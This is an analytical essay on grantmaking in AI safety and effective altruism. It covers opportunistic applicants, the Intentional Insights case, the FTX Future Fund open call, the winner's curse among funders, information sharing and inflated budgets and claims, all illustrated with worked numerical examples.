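Kuhn's result appears only in the last row, where opportunists both last longer and bring in newcomers like themselves. They pass half of all grantees in eight years and 90% in fifteen. If newcomers come from outside and their mix doesn't change, opportunists level off at a third of grantees, even when they are better at getting renewed. Nobody has measured either condition at an AI safety fund.

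The step about information also fits companies better than grants. A manager can control most of what the boss hears about a team, but a grantee can't stop a funder from calling former colleagues. MacAskill wrote that the major funders communicated closely, which would make it harder to fool them one at a time. But if they all rely on the same few people for references, someone who wins over those people can fool several funders at once.

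There is some testimony that sincere people leave. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, abrahamrowe (2026) recalls being on the verge of leaving effective altruism about six months before FTX collapsed. The amount of money and the "lowering of the bar" felt to him like a decline in the community's norms. This supports Kuhn's claim that a change in atmosphere can drive people away, but Rowe objected to the money and the lower standards, which can put people off even if few recipients are frauds.

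Kuhn's critics also pointed out that funders had turned down many committed effective altruists. But a high refusal rate shows only that grants were scarce, not that funders could recognize insincerity. If 170 of 1,700 applicants were opportunists and a fund approved them at the same 4% rate as everyone else, about seven would get grants. More would get them if they were unusually good at saying what funders wanted to hear.

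Another commenter doubted that people divide neatly into opportunists and the rest, since the keenest self-promoter among ten sincere effective altruists might gain the most influence. The commenter had heard, as a joke, that a few weeks of mingling in Oxford would do more for EU policy as a cause than the same time spent writing about it. A self-promoter of this kind cares about the funder's aim and still gets more money than the work deserves. This makes Kuhn's worry more plausible in a mild form, because the pool can shift toward good networkers even if no applicant is a fraud. It also makes it harder to tell how many applicants are opportunists.

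### Intentional Insights

Kuhn could recall only one case of effective altruists expelling an opportunist, which involved Intentional Insights. Gleb Tsipursky ran this small nonprofit, which promoted rational thinking and effective giving. In October 2016, Kaufman, Lewis and colleagues published *Concerns with Intentional Insights*, a long dossier on the nonprofit's conduct. Two of the contributors were Oliver Habryka, who later launched Lightspeed Grants, and Claire Zabel, who worked at what is now Coefficient Giving.

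According to the dossier, Tsipursky repeatedly exaggerated the support he had. In May 2016 the head of Giving What We Can asked him to stop claiming its backing, but in October his website still listed it as an active collaboration. Paid contractors praised his posts without disclosing that they worked for him, and he thanked them as if they were strangers. A document aimed at effective altruists implied that each of his articles for one charity led to more than 600 donations, but the charity said all the articles together led to two or three. Tsipursky had taken the higher figure from a former employee's reference letter.

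Kaufman and colleagues also listed accusations that turned out to be wrong, such as the suggestion that Tsipursky had directly bought fake Facebook likes. They credited him with placing articles in *TIME* and the *Huffington Post*. Tsipursky replied that the contractors had posted in their own time and under their own names, and that some of them donated to the organization. After the criticism began, he introduced a conflict-of-interest policy.

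Commenters disagreed about Tsipursky's motives. Carl Shulman, another contributor, remembered that Tsipursky objected to effective altruism at first and became interested some time after he heard that its donors might fund his work. That looks like joining for the money, but Shulman also noted that Tsipursky said he and his wife paid most of the organization's budget. One commenter thought the whole thing was a con. Another thought a con artist would look for a quick payoff, whereas Tsipursky had put in an enormous amount of time for little money.

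The case supports Kuhn's claim that exposing someone takes far more work than misleading people. Kaufman's *Details Behind the InIn Document* (2016) describes two months of spare-time work, about 2,000 edits and two rounds of comments from Tsipursky. The contributors couldn't agree on what to recommend, so they published only the evidence. Two days later the Centre for Effective Altruism cut ties with Intentional Insights. MacAskill announced the decision in *Setting Community Norms and Values* (2016) and complained that the community had no better way to handle such cases than for volunteers to spend hundreds of hours documenting them.

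But the outcome counts against the claim that opportunists take over. Kaufman first criticized Tsipursky at length in August 2016, ten months after Tsipursky's first post on the forum, and by the end of October Tsipursky had lost most of his standing there. The case is also weak evidence about light vetting, because Tsipursky was appealing to individual donors and readers, years before the FTX money arrived.

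### The Future Fund's open call

The best record of who applies for easy money comes from the open call that the FTX Future Fund launched on February 28, 2022. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reports that the fund offered a quick form, published a long list of example projects and publicized the call heavily on Twitter. Applicants had three weeks. More than 1,700 applied, and the fund approved 69 of them, or 4%, for a total of $26 million to $27 million.

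The first person to read each application rated it out of ten. The numbers of applications below are estimates from the published percentages.

| First reviewer's rating | Share of applications | Approximate number | Share funded | Approximate number funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or higher | 20% | 340 | 18% | 61 |
| 4 or higher | 43% | 730 | 9% | 66 |
| Any | 100% | 1,700 | 4% | 69 |

The roughly 390 applications rated at least 4 but below 6 therefore led to only a handful of grants. Staff could quickly reject the large majority of applications, which had little to do with the fund's goals, but they spent much of their time debating borderline cases. The whole process took about twice as long as they had hoped, and they estimated that their other work was more than twice as valuable per hour.

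This case shows that a short form and a lot of publicity can attract many unsuitable applicants, and that rejecting most of them takes little effort. It doesn't show what light vetting would have let through, because the applications got a real review.

An irrelevant application is poor evidence of bad faith. The fund's areas of interest ranged from AI and pandemics to economic growth, space governance and "empowering exceptional people", so an applicant could honestly misjudge what it would fund. The average grant was about $380,000, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting one had an expected value of $380, enough to justify spending an hour or two on a form. Some applicants asked for enormous sums or forced their projects into the fund's categories, but people who care about the future can do these things too.

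Someone feigning interest would more likely send an application that looks relevant, proposing something close to the listed example projects. Any such applications would therefore be among the better-rated ones, and perhaps among the 69 that received grants. The number of off-target applications can't be used to estimate how many opportunists applied, or even to set an upper limit.

The open call was also supposed to bring in good people from outside. Beckstead and colleagues had hoped for applicants such as technology founders who had read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on risks to humanity's survival, and might start a project if the money was easy to get. Few appeared, and most of the applications that interested the fund came from effective altruists or people already working in its areas.

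One commenter suggested three weeks was too short for outsiders, especially those with full-time jobs, to think of a fundable idea. Another didn't hear of the fund until mid-April, after the deadline, despite having connections to both effective altruism and cryptocurrency. A short form reduces the work of describing a project, but a founder still has to think of one and decide to leave a job for it. People who already had a project, whether or not it suited the fund, could apply in an afternoon. This could explain both the shortage of new founders and the many irrelevant proposals, even if no one acted in bad faith.

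The choice between careful and light review depends as much on founders who don't apply as on unsuitable applicants. In the invented fund, light review looked better once 20 outsiders with strong projects applied. The Future Fund found fewer such people than it expected, though it might have found more if its call had stayed open for a year.

### The warnings return

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the money disappeared and the argument about opportunists stopped. It resumed when people in the field began to expect Anthropic to go public. In early December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who had helped compile the dossier on Intentional Insights, speculated about a listing and the donations that could follow, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Days later jenn wrote that effective altruists had never finished working out how abundant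 money affects a community that relies on trust. jenn thought the unhealthy habits of 2022 had persisted and that new money could intensify them.

A commenter on jenn's post explained why opportunists might be a particular problem among the projects that light vetting aims to catch. The greatest gains often come from neglected, unproven opportunities. Funders understand these less well, and the people who propose them tend to have shorter records, so such proposals are easier to fake. If that is right, a funder can't just rely on experience with ordinary projects to recognize opportunists among unusual ones. Another commenter had been engaged with these subjects since before 2000 and had occasionally asked for money, but had never received serious funding. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that interest and the right vocabulary weren't always enough to get funded.

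In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the leading US AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving across all causes, according to the Associated Press. A forum post titled *Are we now in the vulture-feeding business?* then asked whether it was wise to announce so publicly that billions were coming. One commenter objected that "vultures" was an insulting word for people rationally looking for funding. The commenter shared the concern about the community's culture but thought many projects could do well under leaders who hadn't thought much about effective altruism. On that view, a funder should care more about whether applicants can do the work than about whether they share its beliefs.

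Both jenn and the 2026 post quote the same passage from CitizenTen, and neither adds a new case of someone feigning interest to get a grant. The boasts in all three places therefore come from one 2022 post, in which CitizenTen called the evidence hearsay. The later writers have a stronger case about incentives because the sums are much larger, but most of the Anthropic money hasn't reached funders yet, so applicants have had little chance to respond to it.

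### No confirmed fraud and no count

No prosecutor appears to have charged anyone with faking interest to get an AI safety grant, and no funder appears to have published a count of applications it judged to be in bad faith. The nearest thing to fraud in these discussions is MacAskill's 2016 example of someone who used the effective altruism name to solicit "donations" to a company that could never have become a nonprofit. He didn't identify the person or say how much they raised. The most serious fraud in this history was by a donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fortune paid for the Future Fund. He received a 25-year prison sentence for cryptocurrency fraud.

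The absence of cases is weak evidence that opportunists are rare. Pretending to care about AI safety isn't a crime, and a grantee who does the promised work may have defrauded nobody. A funder who spends less than an hour on an application is unlikely to discover a false motive, and may prefer to let a disappointing grant expire without accusing anyone. The evidence makes it likely that some opportunists exist, but it isn't enough to estimate even roughly what percentage of applicants they are.

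## Rejected projects that apply to the next funder

A fund's applicant pool can get worse even if every applicant is sincere. People whose projects are rejected usually still believe in them and apply elsewhere. The next funder therefore receives a mix of projects that no one has reviewed and projects that other funders have rejected, often without knowing which are which. If it reviews them lightly, it will fund more of the rejected ones than it would under careful review.

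Economists call this the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, such as those in which oil companies bid for drilling rights on a tract of land. The oil is worth about the same to every company, but each has to estimate how much there is. The company with the highest estimate wins, and that estimate is probably too high. Thaler (1988) notes that the winner may lose money or just earn less than it expected. Fully rational bidders would avoid the curse by bidding less, but Thaler adds that bidding rationally can be difficult.

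When a funder approves a project that several others declined, it is in a similar position to a winning bidder, even if it pays a fixed grant. It may have seen something the others missed, or it may have overestimated the project.

### What two refusals imply

Suppose 300 of 1,000 new projects are good. Two careful funders judge each project independently, and each approves 70% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. A third funder vets lightly and approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones.

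| Earlier refusals | Good projects left | Bad projects left | Good ones the light funder approves | Bad ones it approves | Chance that an approved project is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 700 | 240 | 210 | 53% |
| One | 90 | 560 | 72 | 168 | 30% |
| Two | 27 | 448 | 22 | 134 | 14% |

The light funder is equally accurate in every row. A smaller share of the projects it approves are good in the last row because the careful funders have already funded 273 of the 300 good projects and only 252 of the 700 bad ones. At $50,000 per grant, the light funder spends about $94,000 per good project when the projects are new, and about $361,000 after two other funders have rejected them.

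More careful review by the third funder would help only a little. If it were as accurate as the first two, 17% of the twice-refused projects it approved would be good, instead of 14%. Knowing about the refusals would help more, because the funder could then ask for better evidence or decline.

In the example, funders refuse a project only if they think it is bad, but real funders also run out of money. If each careful funder could pay for only half of the projects it liked, and picked them at random, a project that the light funder approved after two refusals would have a 37% chance of being good. In July 2026 grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety projects seeking money, finished giving away $1 million. It funded 33 of 581 applications, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Reviewers had endorsed 91 and screened out 143. At least 58 endorsed projects got nothing, and another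 funder should count that refusal against them much less than it would for the 143 that reviewers screened out.

### Measured effects in lending

Nobody appears to have measured the winner's curse among AI safety funders. Lending is a useful comparison because lenders can count defaults. Carmichael (2017), in *The Winner's Curse in an Online Lending Market*, studied Lending Club and Prosper, the two largest US websites for personal loans funded by investors. Carmichael matched dates, small cities and lengths of employment to identify 192 people who got a loan from Prosper after Lending Club had rejected them. They were twice as likely to default as other Prosper borrowers with the same interest rate, loan amount and repayment period.

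The curse also worked in the other direction, with Lending Club's borrowers 75% more likely to default if Prosper had canceled their loan listing. Both companies set their terms by algorithm, and Carmichael attributes the effect to differences in how they processed information. Grantmakers may also have private knowledge, such as how an applicant's last project went, which could make their refusals more informative than a lender's.

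New funders may be especially exposed to previously rejected projects. Shaffer (1997), in *The Winner's Curse in Banking*, points out that a new bank gets the usual applicants plus a backlog of people existing banks have refused. Consistent with this, US commercial banks in their third to sixth years wrote off loans at roughly twice the rate of mature banks in records for 1986–1995. Inexperience could also explain the losses, though Shaffer thinks that unlikely because regulators require new banks to put experienced people in key positions.

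AI safety has several new funders, and many Anthropic employees may soon start giving. Both could inherit a similar backlog of rejected projects. Shaffer expects rejected borrowers to give up eventually, since each application takes some effort or money, but funders with quick applications make it easy to keep trying. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that began making grants at scale in 2026, offers up to $20,000 through a form that takes about 15 minutes.

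### When funders make the same mistakes

The 14% figure depends on the funders judging independently. If the second funder always copied the first, its refusal would add no information, and a project that the light funder approved would have a 30% chance of being good. If the second funder copied the first funder's decision half the time, the chance would be 24%.

The light funder's judgment may also overlap with the others'. Suppose all three funders see the same evidence and rank projects identically, but the light funder sets a lower bar. It then approves everything the careful funders approve, plus only 100 of the projects they refuse, 30 of them good and 70 bad.

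Shaffer shows that in a market with 20 banks, a shared credit test that is right only 53% of the time leads to the same loss rate as 20 independent tests that are each right 90% of the time. With a shared test, a bad borrower can't keep applying until some bank makes a mistake.

But shared judgment also means that a good project rejected by one funder can't find another who disagrees. If all 1,000 projects apply to the three funders in turn, the totals are as follows.

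| | Independent judgments | Same evidence and ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Good projects that someone funds, out of 300 | 295 | 240 |
| Bad projects that someone funds, out of 700 | 386 | 210 |

Independence adds 55 good projects and 176 bad ones, which a hits-based funder might gladly accept.

Reviewers of science grants often disagree. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites correlations between reviewers' ratings of 0.18 to 0.37 in nine programs at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, though, found high agreement among reviewers of a European Union research program. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found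 that most of the factors it studied, such as reviewers' experience and expertise, had at most small effects on agreement.

AI safety grantmakers may agree with each other more than academic reviewers do, since there are few of them and they often ask the same people for references. If so, the winner's curse is weaker than in the example where funders judge independently, and more good projects get no funding.

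### What the Long-Term Future Fund refused

Linch, who reviewed applications for the LTFF part-time, writes in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022) that when the LTFF seriously considered a project and rejected it, the reason was usually the applicant's competence or fit for the work. A funder who reads only the proposal would miss these problems.

In August 2023 Linch published anonymized examples of projects that the LTFF or another central funder had rejected. Other grantmakers or private donors later funded many of them. Some applicants had received an earlier LTFF grant and produced no results, without explaining why. Others had produced mediocre results, which Linch thought was perhaps the most common reason for rejection on the list. One academic had published work that an acquaintance in a neighboring field thought lacked rigor. The list also included unoriginal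 research presented as new, and work that the reviewers couldn't distinguish from capabilities research.

Some cases involved possible harm. Another grantmaker warned the LTFF of serious doubts about a project leader's competence in a sensitive field. Linch also investigated rumors about an applicant and found problems serious enough to refuse the grant. Linch's examples of such problems were plagiarism, faked data and broken contracts.

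Several donors told another LTFF manager that they had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would fund them and they could pay sooner than it could. They had not asked the LTFF for its view of the projects. When the manager checked, the LTFF had already rejected several of them, and the manager doubted that some of the others would meet the fund's bar.

Linch also described a case where caution would have been a mistake. Before Linch could finish investigating some minor concerns about an applicant's history, another grantmaker funded the project, apparently without the same checks. Linch later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the concerns had come true.

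These examples show that other funders sometimes pay for projects the LTFF refused for serious reasons. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because Linch altered or merged some cases and chose them partly for their bearing on harm. Linch says most refusals happened simply because the expected results didn't justify the cost.

### Why the reasons stay private

Linch gave several reasons for not publishing such judgments. Some of the judgments rest on information shared in confidence. Writing them up takes time, and publishing them can look like an attack on someone with less power and may provoke anger. Other funders might treat a subjective opinion as fact. Some promising people might not apply if they risked public criticism.

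Applicants often don't know why they were turned down. Linch argued in 2022 that detailed feedback is rarely worth a grantmaker's time, because it seldom turns a rejected project into an excellent one. So even an honest applicant may not be able to tell the next funder what the last one thought. The next funder can't easily tell whether others never considered the project, or whether they rejected it for good reasons, bad reasons or reasons that don't apply to it as a funder.

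### When one approval is enough

A harmful project can hurt everyone, including the funders who rejected it, whereas one that merely wastes money hurts mainly the funder who chose it. If any one of several well-meaning people can go ahead with something, it will happen too often, because the most optimistic person decides. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

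In the model, each judge estimates a project's value with a random error whose standard deviation is one unit. If the true value is minus one, a single judge has a 16% chance of thinking it is positive. With four judges, there is about a 50% chance that at least one makes this mistake, even if none of them is selfish or biased.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest sharing evidence, deferring to the group, or requiring a higher estimate before acting. In a version of the model where projects are worth zero on average, a person acting alone should approve anything with an estimate above zero. If two people could each approve it, both should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four people, each should require at least 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* emphasizes that the curse depends on people failing to adjust in this way. A fast funder could raise its threshold without contacting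 anyone, but would need a rough idea of how many others had considered the project.

A shared blacklist could create the opposite problem. Bostrom and colleagues note that if any one person can block an action, good actions will happen too rarely, because the most pessimistic person decides. If every funder refused a project after one funder warned against it, that funder would effectively have a veto.

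### The case for missing nothing

A commenter from Manifund found Linch's examples useful but doubted that adverse selection deserved much of Manifund's effort. The commenter thought AI safety grants seemed less like admitting a class of students, where the average matters, than like investing in early-stage startups, where one enormous success can pay for 99 failures. Another commenter objected that an investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a grant can do harm by funding combative, unconvincing outreach or someone who handles dangerous information badly.

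The Manifund commenter agreed that this mattered and offered two invented portfolios of 100 projects.

| | Great projects | Harmful projects | Projects worth about zero | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild harm | 1 worth +1,000 | 4 worth −100 each | 95 | +600 |
| Severe harm | 2 worth +1,000 each | 3 worth −1,000 each | 95 | −1,000 |

Leaving aside the cost of the grants, funding everything in the first portfolio makes sense unless the funder has a good filter. A filter that removed all four harmful projects would be worth using only if it had less than a 40% chance of also removing the great one. The second portfolio contains twice as many great projects, but funding none of it is better than funding all of it.

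The commenter believed that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and that the best often don't look impressive at first. The commenter's example was Manifold, a prediction-market company that the writer Scott Alexander's grant program funded after the startup accelerator Y Combinator and an effective altruist program in the Bahamas had turned it down. Manifold later became well known, but one success picked by someone involved in it is weak evidence about rejected projects in general.

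The portfolios also leave out each project's history. Suppose the projects in the first portfolio apply to the two careful funders from the earlier example, and each funder approves the great project 70% of the time and every other project 20% of the time. After both have decided, the great project has only a 9% chance of still needing money, while an average of 2.6 of the four harmful ones still do. The expected value of funding everything that remains falls from +600 to −166.

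If the careful funders can't recognize the great project and approve it only 20% of the time, the remaining projects are worth +384. The total is positive as long as each careful funder is more than about 51% likely to miss the great project. So the Manifund argument depends on how often experienced funders miss great projects and how harmful the worst projects are, and nobody has measured either in AI safety.

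### Asking the other funders

In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (March 2026), Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, recommended that before funding a project that others could have funded, a grantmaker ask the people who might know something about it. Asking won't always settle the matter, since some of what they know may be secret or take too long to explain. Stein-Perlman notes that many of the post's points come from reasoning, not experience.

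Stein-Perlman thinks light vetting is reasonable when a grantmaker has no time to investigate and the worst outcome is wasted money. But a funder who is easy to exploit encourages applicants to exploit them, for example by delaying a request until it is urgent. Stein-Perlman also wants grantmakers to spend more time finding or creating excellent projects. Moving $1 million from a project that just meets the funding bar to one ten times as good gains $9 million worth of value, compared with $500,000 for one 1.5 times as good. A project that a grantmaker helped create also has no hidden history of rejections.

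In 2023 the LTFF and one team at what is now Coefficient Giving had been comparing notes semi-systematically for about a year, though data protection made this difficult for most applications. Linch thought funders should share information that was hard for others to find out, such as whether someone had received an earlier grant, how good its private results were, and what an investigation of their conduct had concluded. Linch would not pass on the mere fact that a proposal fell below the funding bar, an opinion of published work the other funder could read, or something told in confidence, such as a family tragedy that had interrupted a project.

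Asking other funders takes time on both sides. The Manifund commenter said Manifund had checked with the LTFF or Lightspeed Grants on two of its first 20 or so grants, and suggested doing so mainly for grants above $50,000. Each extra person consulted can delay the decision, which has to wait for the slowest reply. A fund that works in rounds can send out 40 names at once, but one that decides continuously has to interrupt people repeatedly.

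BlueDot made about 1,250 grants in the first ten months of 2026, averaging roughly $7,300, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Asking two other funders about each would have meant some 2,500 questions. A grantmaker who directs $30 million a year, as Muehlhauser expected of a new hire at Coefficient Giving, would direct about $2,500 in the time taken by even a ten-minute reply. Small projects are also less likely to have come to another funder's attention, so it makes sense to save most checks for grants that are large or could do harm.

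Some people objected to funders sharing information about applicants. One commenter was uncomfortable with grantmakers telling each other things they wouldn't tell the applicant. Another argued that proven misconduct, such as faking data, should be public, but that funders should make up their own minds about most other matters. Otherwise, this commenter argued, funders could pass around an acquaintance's casual opinion of an applicant without the applicant ever hearing it. Linch replied that claiming familiar research as new is a matter of character, and that other funders might not have the time or expertise to discover it.

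Sharing can also spread mistakes. If funders copy one another's verdicts, they become like the correlated judges in the earlier example and leave more good projects unfunded. They can reduce this risk by sharing evidence that another funder can check and weigh, such as "the last grant produced no report," rather than a verdict such as "we weren't impressed."

### Newer shared systems

Several projects have tried to make this information easier to find. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) describes a database where applicants can list their current funding needs and the status of their applications to other funders, and where reviewers can publish their top picks. Brooks acknowledged that public criticism could harm people and that applicants might compete for popularity. The team had not decided how to handle negative comments.

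Brooks (2026) explains in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* that the site made most application details public for its first grant round but let funders request access to reviewers' private comments. One commenter worried that reviewers would anchor on the first few opinions or on familiar names, and suggested collecting their views privately before any discussion. Brooks answered that the team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from each other but decided against it for that round. Hiding the scores until everyone had voted would have kept the judgments more independent, and reviewers could still have shared what they knew afterward.

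SFF has added a more limited check. In 2026 it asked nine outside organizations to give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain, on 30 to 35 proposed grants with disputed benefits and harms. The panel can't approve or veto a grant, so a single negative opinion can't block a project.

Lightcone Commons, Habryka's platform, goes further by letting participating funders see all applications and almost all evaluations before they commit any money. Evaluators can debate each other's reasoning in comments. From the second round on, they will also be able to read past comments about an applicant if the commenters made them widely visible. Zvi says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that participants must be trusted to keep information confidential. The first round was expected to distribute about $45 million, so a large share of the field's smaller funders and evaluators may now see the same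 evidence.

The platform has no vetoes, so one enthusiastic funder can still pay for a project that everyone else rejects. According to *Lightcone Commons*, evaluators can choose to show a document to all funders and other evaluators but not to the platform's regrantors. Regrantors, who can pay fastest, may therefore be unable to see a warning that was shared with everyone else.

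## Inflated budgets, inflated claims and machine-written proposals

Proposal inflation means asking for more money, or promising more, than the applicant believes is warranted. Opportunists do it, and so do honest people with good projects once they expect everyone else to. Funders who share information can find out who has already refused a project, but they learn less about whether its budget is padded, because the applicant may have sent the same budget to all of them.

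### How padding spreads

Suppose a fund has $4 million and 100 applicants who each need $40,000. If they all ask for what they need, the money covers everyone. If requests exceed the budget, the fund cuts them all by the same percentage, which takes no review time. If one applicant asks for $50,000 instead, that applicant gets $49,875 and each of the others loses about $100.

If everyone asks for $50,000, the fund cuts each request by a fifth and they all get $40,000 again, so padding gains them nothing. But anyone who still asks for $40,000 gets about $32,000, and will probably ask for $50,000 next year. Padding also has no natural limit. If everyone else asks for $80,000, the fund cuts requests by about half, and someone who honestly asks for $40,000 gets only about $20,000.

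A careful reviewer could remove the unnecessary $10,000 from padded budgets and leave honest requests alone. A fund with light vetting doesn't have time for this. It could pay every approved request in full, which protects honest applicants but makes padding profitable. Its $4 million would then cover 80 projects instead of 100.

Applicants can inflate the results they promise in the same way. Suppose several training programs each expect to produce 12 researchers but promise 15, and reviewers have learned to discount such promises by a fifth. Reviewers will then expect only 9.6 researchers from a program that honestly promises 12. If the fund wants at least 10, the honest program gets nothing, whereas the honest budget was cut by only a fifth. Promises are also harder to check than budgets. A funder can compare a budget with salaries and receipts, but may never find out whether a project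 made advanced AI less dangerous.

### Requests for hundreds of millions

The FTX Future Fund's open call encouraged people to propose massively scalable projects. Some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Beckstead and colleagues. The fund had wanted projects that started no larger than necessary and could grow enormously once they showed signs of success, but it received few. Only 14 of the 69 grants from the call were for $500,000 or more.

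Applicants can easily request a large budget, but showing that a project could grow a hundredfold without becoming less cost-effective is much harder, and often nobody knows until someone has tried a small version. So people who had been told to think big mostly responded by proposing large budgets. Beckstead and colleagues also complained that many proposals were too vague, and said they found first drafts and prototypes much more interesting than abstract descriptions.

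They don't say how many applicants asked for such sums, or whether those applicants believed they could spend the money well. They appreciated the boldness and were glad to see some of the large proposals. The episode is good evidence that applicants respond to what a funder says it wants, but we can't tell from it how much of the response was exaggeration.

### How SFF's method rewarded large requests

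SFF's method of dividing money gave applicants a reason to ask for more. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and temporary SFF evaluator in 2021 and 2024, describes how the method changed between those rounds in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*. In 2021, each evaluator entered the value of the first dollar to each organization, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between them. Software then handed out each evaluator's money $1,000 at a time, always to the organization where that evaluator valued the next dollar most.

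Suppose the value of each extra dollar given to an organization falls steadily from 10 for the first dollar to zero when the organization has all the money it can use. Suppose also that the evaluator's money runs out when the next dollar would be worth 5 at every organization. An organization that can use $200,000 gets $100,000. If it persuades the evaluator that it can use $400,000, the estimated value falls half as fast and it gets $200,000, even though its best ideas are no better.

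Zvi pointed out after the 2021 round that the process rewarded large requests. In 2024 he saw many applications for far more than the organization had ever spent, and he attributed this partly to his own advice. But by then nearly every organization wanted to expand, and other major funders had stepped back from entire areas. A large request can also simply reflect an organization's size. METR, which tests advanced AI models, had a budget that was quickly outgrowing SFF's, and Zvi thought its work was excellent.

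By 2024 SFF had changed the curves so that an evaluator could give an organization's first $100,000 a very high priority and anything beyond that little or no value. Zvi also checked whether each request was reasonable for that organization, and tried to reward modest ones. He guessed that asking for more still helped applicants on average, though less than before, and said it had backfired with at least one evaluator.

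This kind of adjustment takes judgment, and the evaluators had little time for it. Each had well over 100 applications, and Zvi read most of them only once. Favoring modest requests can also be a mistake. Zvi worried more that nonprofit salaries and budgets were too low to attract good people or let them be fully productive. The applicant who asked Mendel for $10,000 of computing time had asked for too little, and ended up with $1 million.

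### World-saving stories for modest projects

Application forms can encourage exaggeration too. Lightspeed Grants and the LTFF both asked what impact a project would have on the world, and SFF asked for an organization's plan to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Elizabeth (2023), in *Grant applications and grand narratives*, recalls applying to all three, typically for narrow projects such as giving nutrition tests to vegans in effective altruism. Elizabeth thought that project more likely to produce results than vague research on alignment strategy, but it felt "small and sad" next to the question about the world. Elizabeth was tempted to invent a larger impact and then, since lying is wrong, to give up on the application.

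The application form could change the project as well as its description. While applying to Lightspeed for money to review research on stimulants, Elizabeth started adding a plan to develop a protocol for people to test their own medication, but didn't want to do that work and removed the plan before submitting. An applicant who left it in might have won a larger grant for work they didn't want to do.

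Such questions may also deter honest applicants. Several people had urged a friend of Elizabeth's to apply, but the friend organized community events because they enjoyed it, and struggled to justify this as a way to prevent human extinction. Someone willing to lie would have had no trouble. If this is common, a question meant to find important projects makes the applicant pool less honest.

One commenter replied that changing the form wouldn't remove the pressure, because every funder wants as much impact as possible for its money. The commenter also thought a believable story about changing the world was some evidence that a project could do so, as with monitoring wastewater for new pandemics. Elizabeth agreed that the best applicants have both a big goal and a good understanding of how to reach it, but ranked people with a good understanding and a modest goal above people with a grand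 goal and a mediocre understanding. Elizabeth feared that funders who reward grand goals too much will get more applicants of the second kind.

Elizabeth had also won a grant by saying only that the project would improve how effective altruists reason, without claiming it would save the world. This suggests that funders may accept a more modest answer than applicants expect. But Elizabeth had a good idea of what the judges wanted and knew that Lightspeed would ask follow-up questions if necessary, so a newcomer would have had more reason to exaggerate.

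Elizabeth suggested asking applicants for a range of outcomes, from one they would beat 95% of the time to one they would reach once in a thousand attempts. Applicants could then describe their greatest hopes without presenting them as a forecast, and the funder would have a result to hold them to. Another suggestion was to let applicants compare their project with one the funder had already supported. These ideas came from a few hours of brainstorming, and no funder seems to have measured whether they reduce exaggeration.

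### Asking high as an opening bid

Some people see nothing dishonest in a high request, because they think everyone knows it will be negotiated down. In 2022 Trevor Klee criticized the sums requested by finalists in a grant contest run by Clearer Thinking. A commenter who was helping to run a prediction tournament on the contest answered that you generally "ask for more than you need, because there's only room to negotiate ..." The commenter expected very few applicants, if any, to get the full amount. Another participant complained that Klee had misdescribed several of the projects.

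Klee replied that spending $50,000 to promote an app would be normal for an investor but would be a lot for someone trying to improve the world, who could buy many mosquito nets with it. This is a reason not to fund the app, though it doesn't show that the applicant was dishonest.

The comparison with an asking price holds only if the funder bargains. A funder that spends an hour on an application, then pays the full amount or nothing, gives the most money to whoever best guesses the highest amount it will accept. Newcomers who don't know that padding is customary also ask for less, as with the $32,000 grant. Clearer Thinking had a simple remedy: its form asked what each applicant could achieve with $30,000. Most applicants described a smaller version of their project. A funder can compare the two plans to see what the extra money would buy, without guessing how much of the request is padding.

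### Promotional words in science grants

No AI safety funder seems to have compared what applicants requested or promised with what their projects needed or delivered. The closest measurements come from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022) examined the summaries of 901,717 funded projects from 1985 to 2020. It identified 139 adjectives that had changed in frequency and were often promotional, such as "groundbreaking" and "unprecedented." An adjective counted as promotional if the writer could have deleted it or chosen a more neutral one without losing information.

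Of the 139 words, 130 became more common. The share of summaries containing at least one of them rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020. The overall frequency of adjectives hardly changed, so applicants were choosing different adjectives rather than using more. In *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023) found that 133 of the same words had also become more common in 2.4 million journal abstracts about NIH-funded research.

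The applicants may have learned some of this language from NIH. In another 2022 paper, *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell searched 16,495 of NIH's own funding announcements and found 138 of the 139 words. The words' combined frequency rose by 41% between 1992 and 2020. For 55 of them, use in announcements and in applications rose and fell together. The Future Fund's applicants were likewise responding to a call for massive scale.

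*Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared funded and rejected biomedical proposals, since funded ones alone can't show whether promotional words help. It covered 9,096 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark and 2,439 to NIH from one university. Promotional words made up 1.02% of the text in the foundation's funded proposals and 0.98% in its rejected ones, a difference of about one word in a typical 2,800-word proposal. After adjusting for applicants' past success and other factors, an extra percentage point of promotional words, which would double the amount in a typical proposal, was associated with roughly 50% higher odds of funding at both funders.

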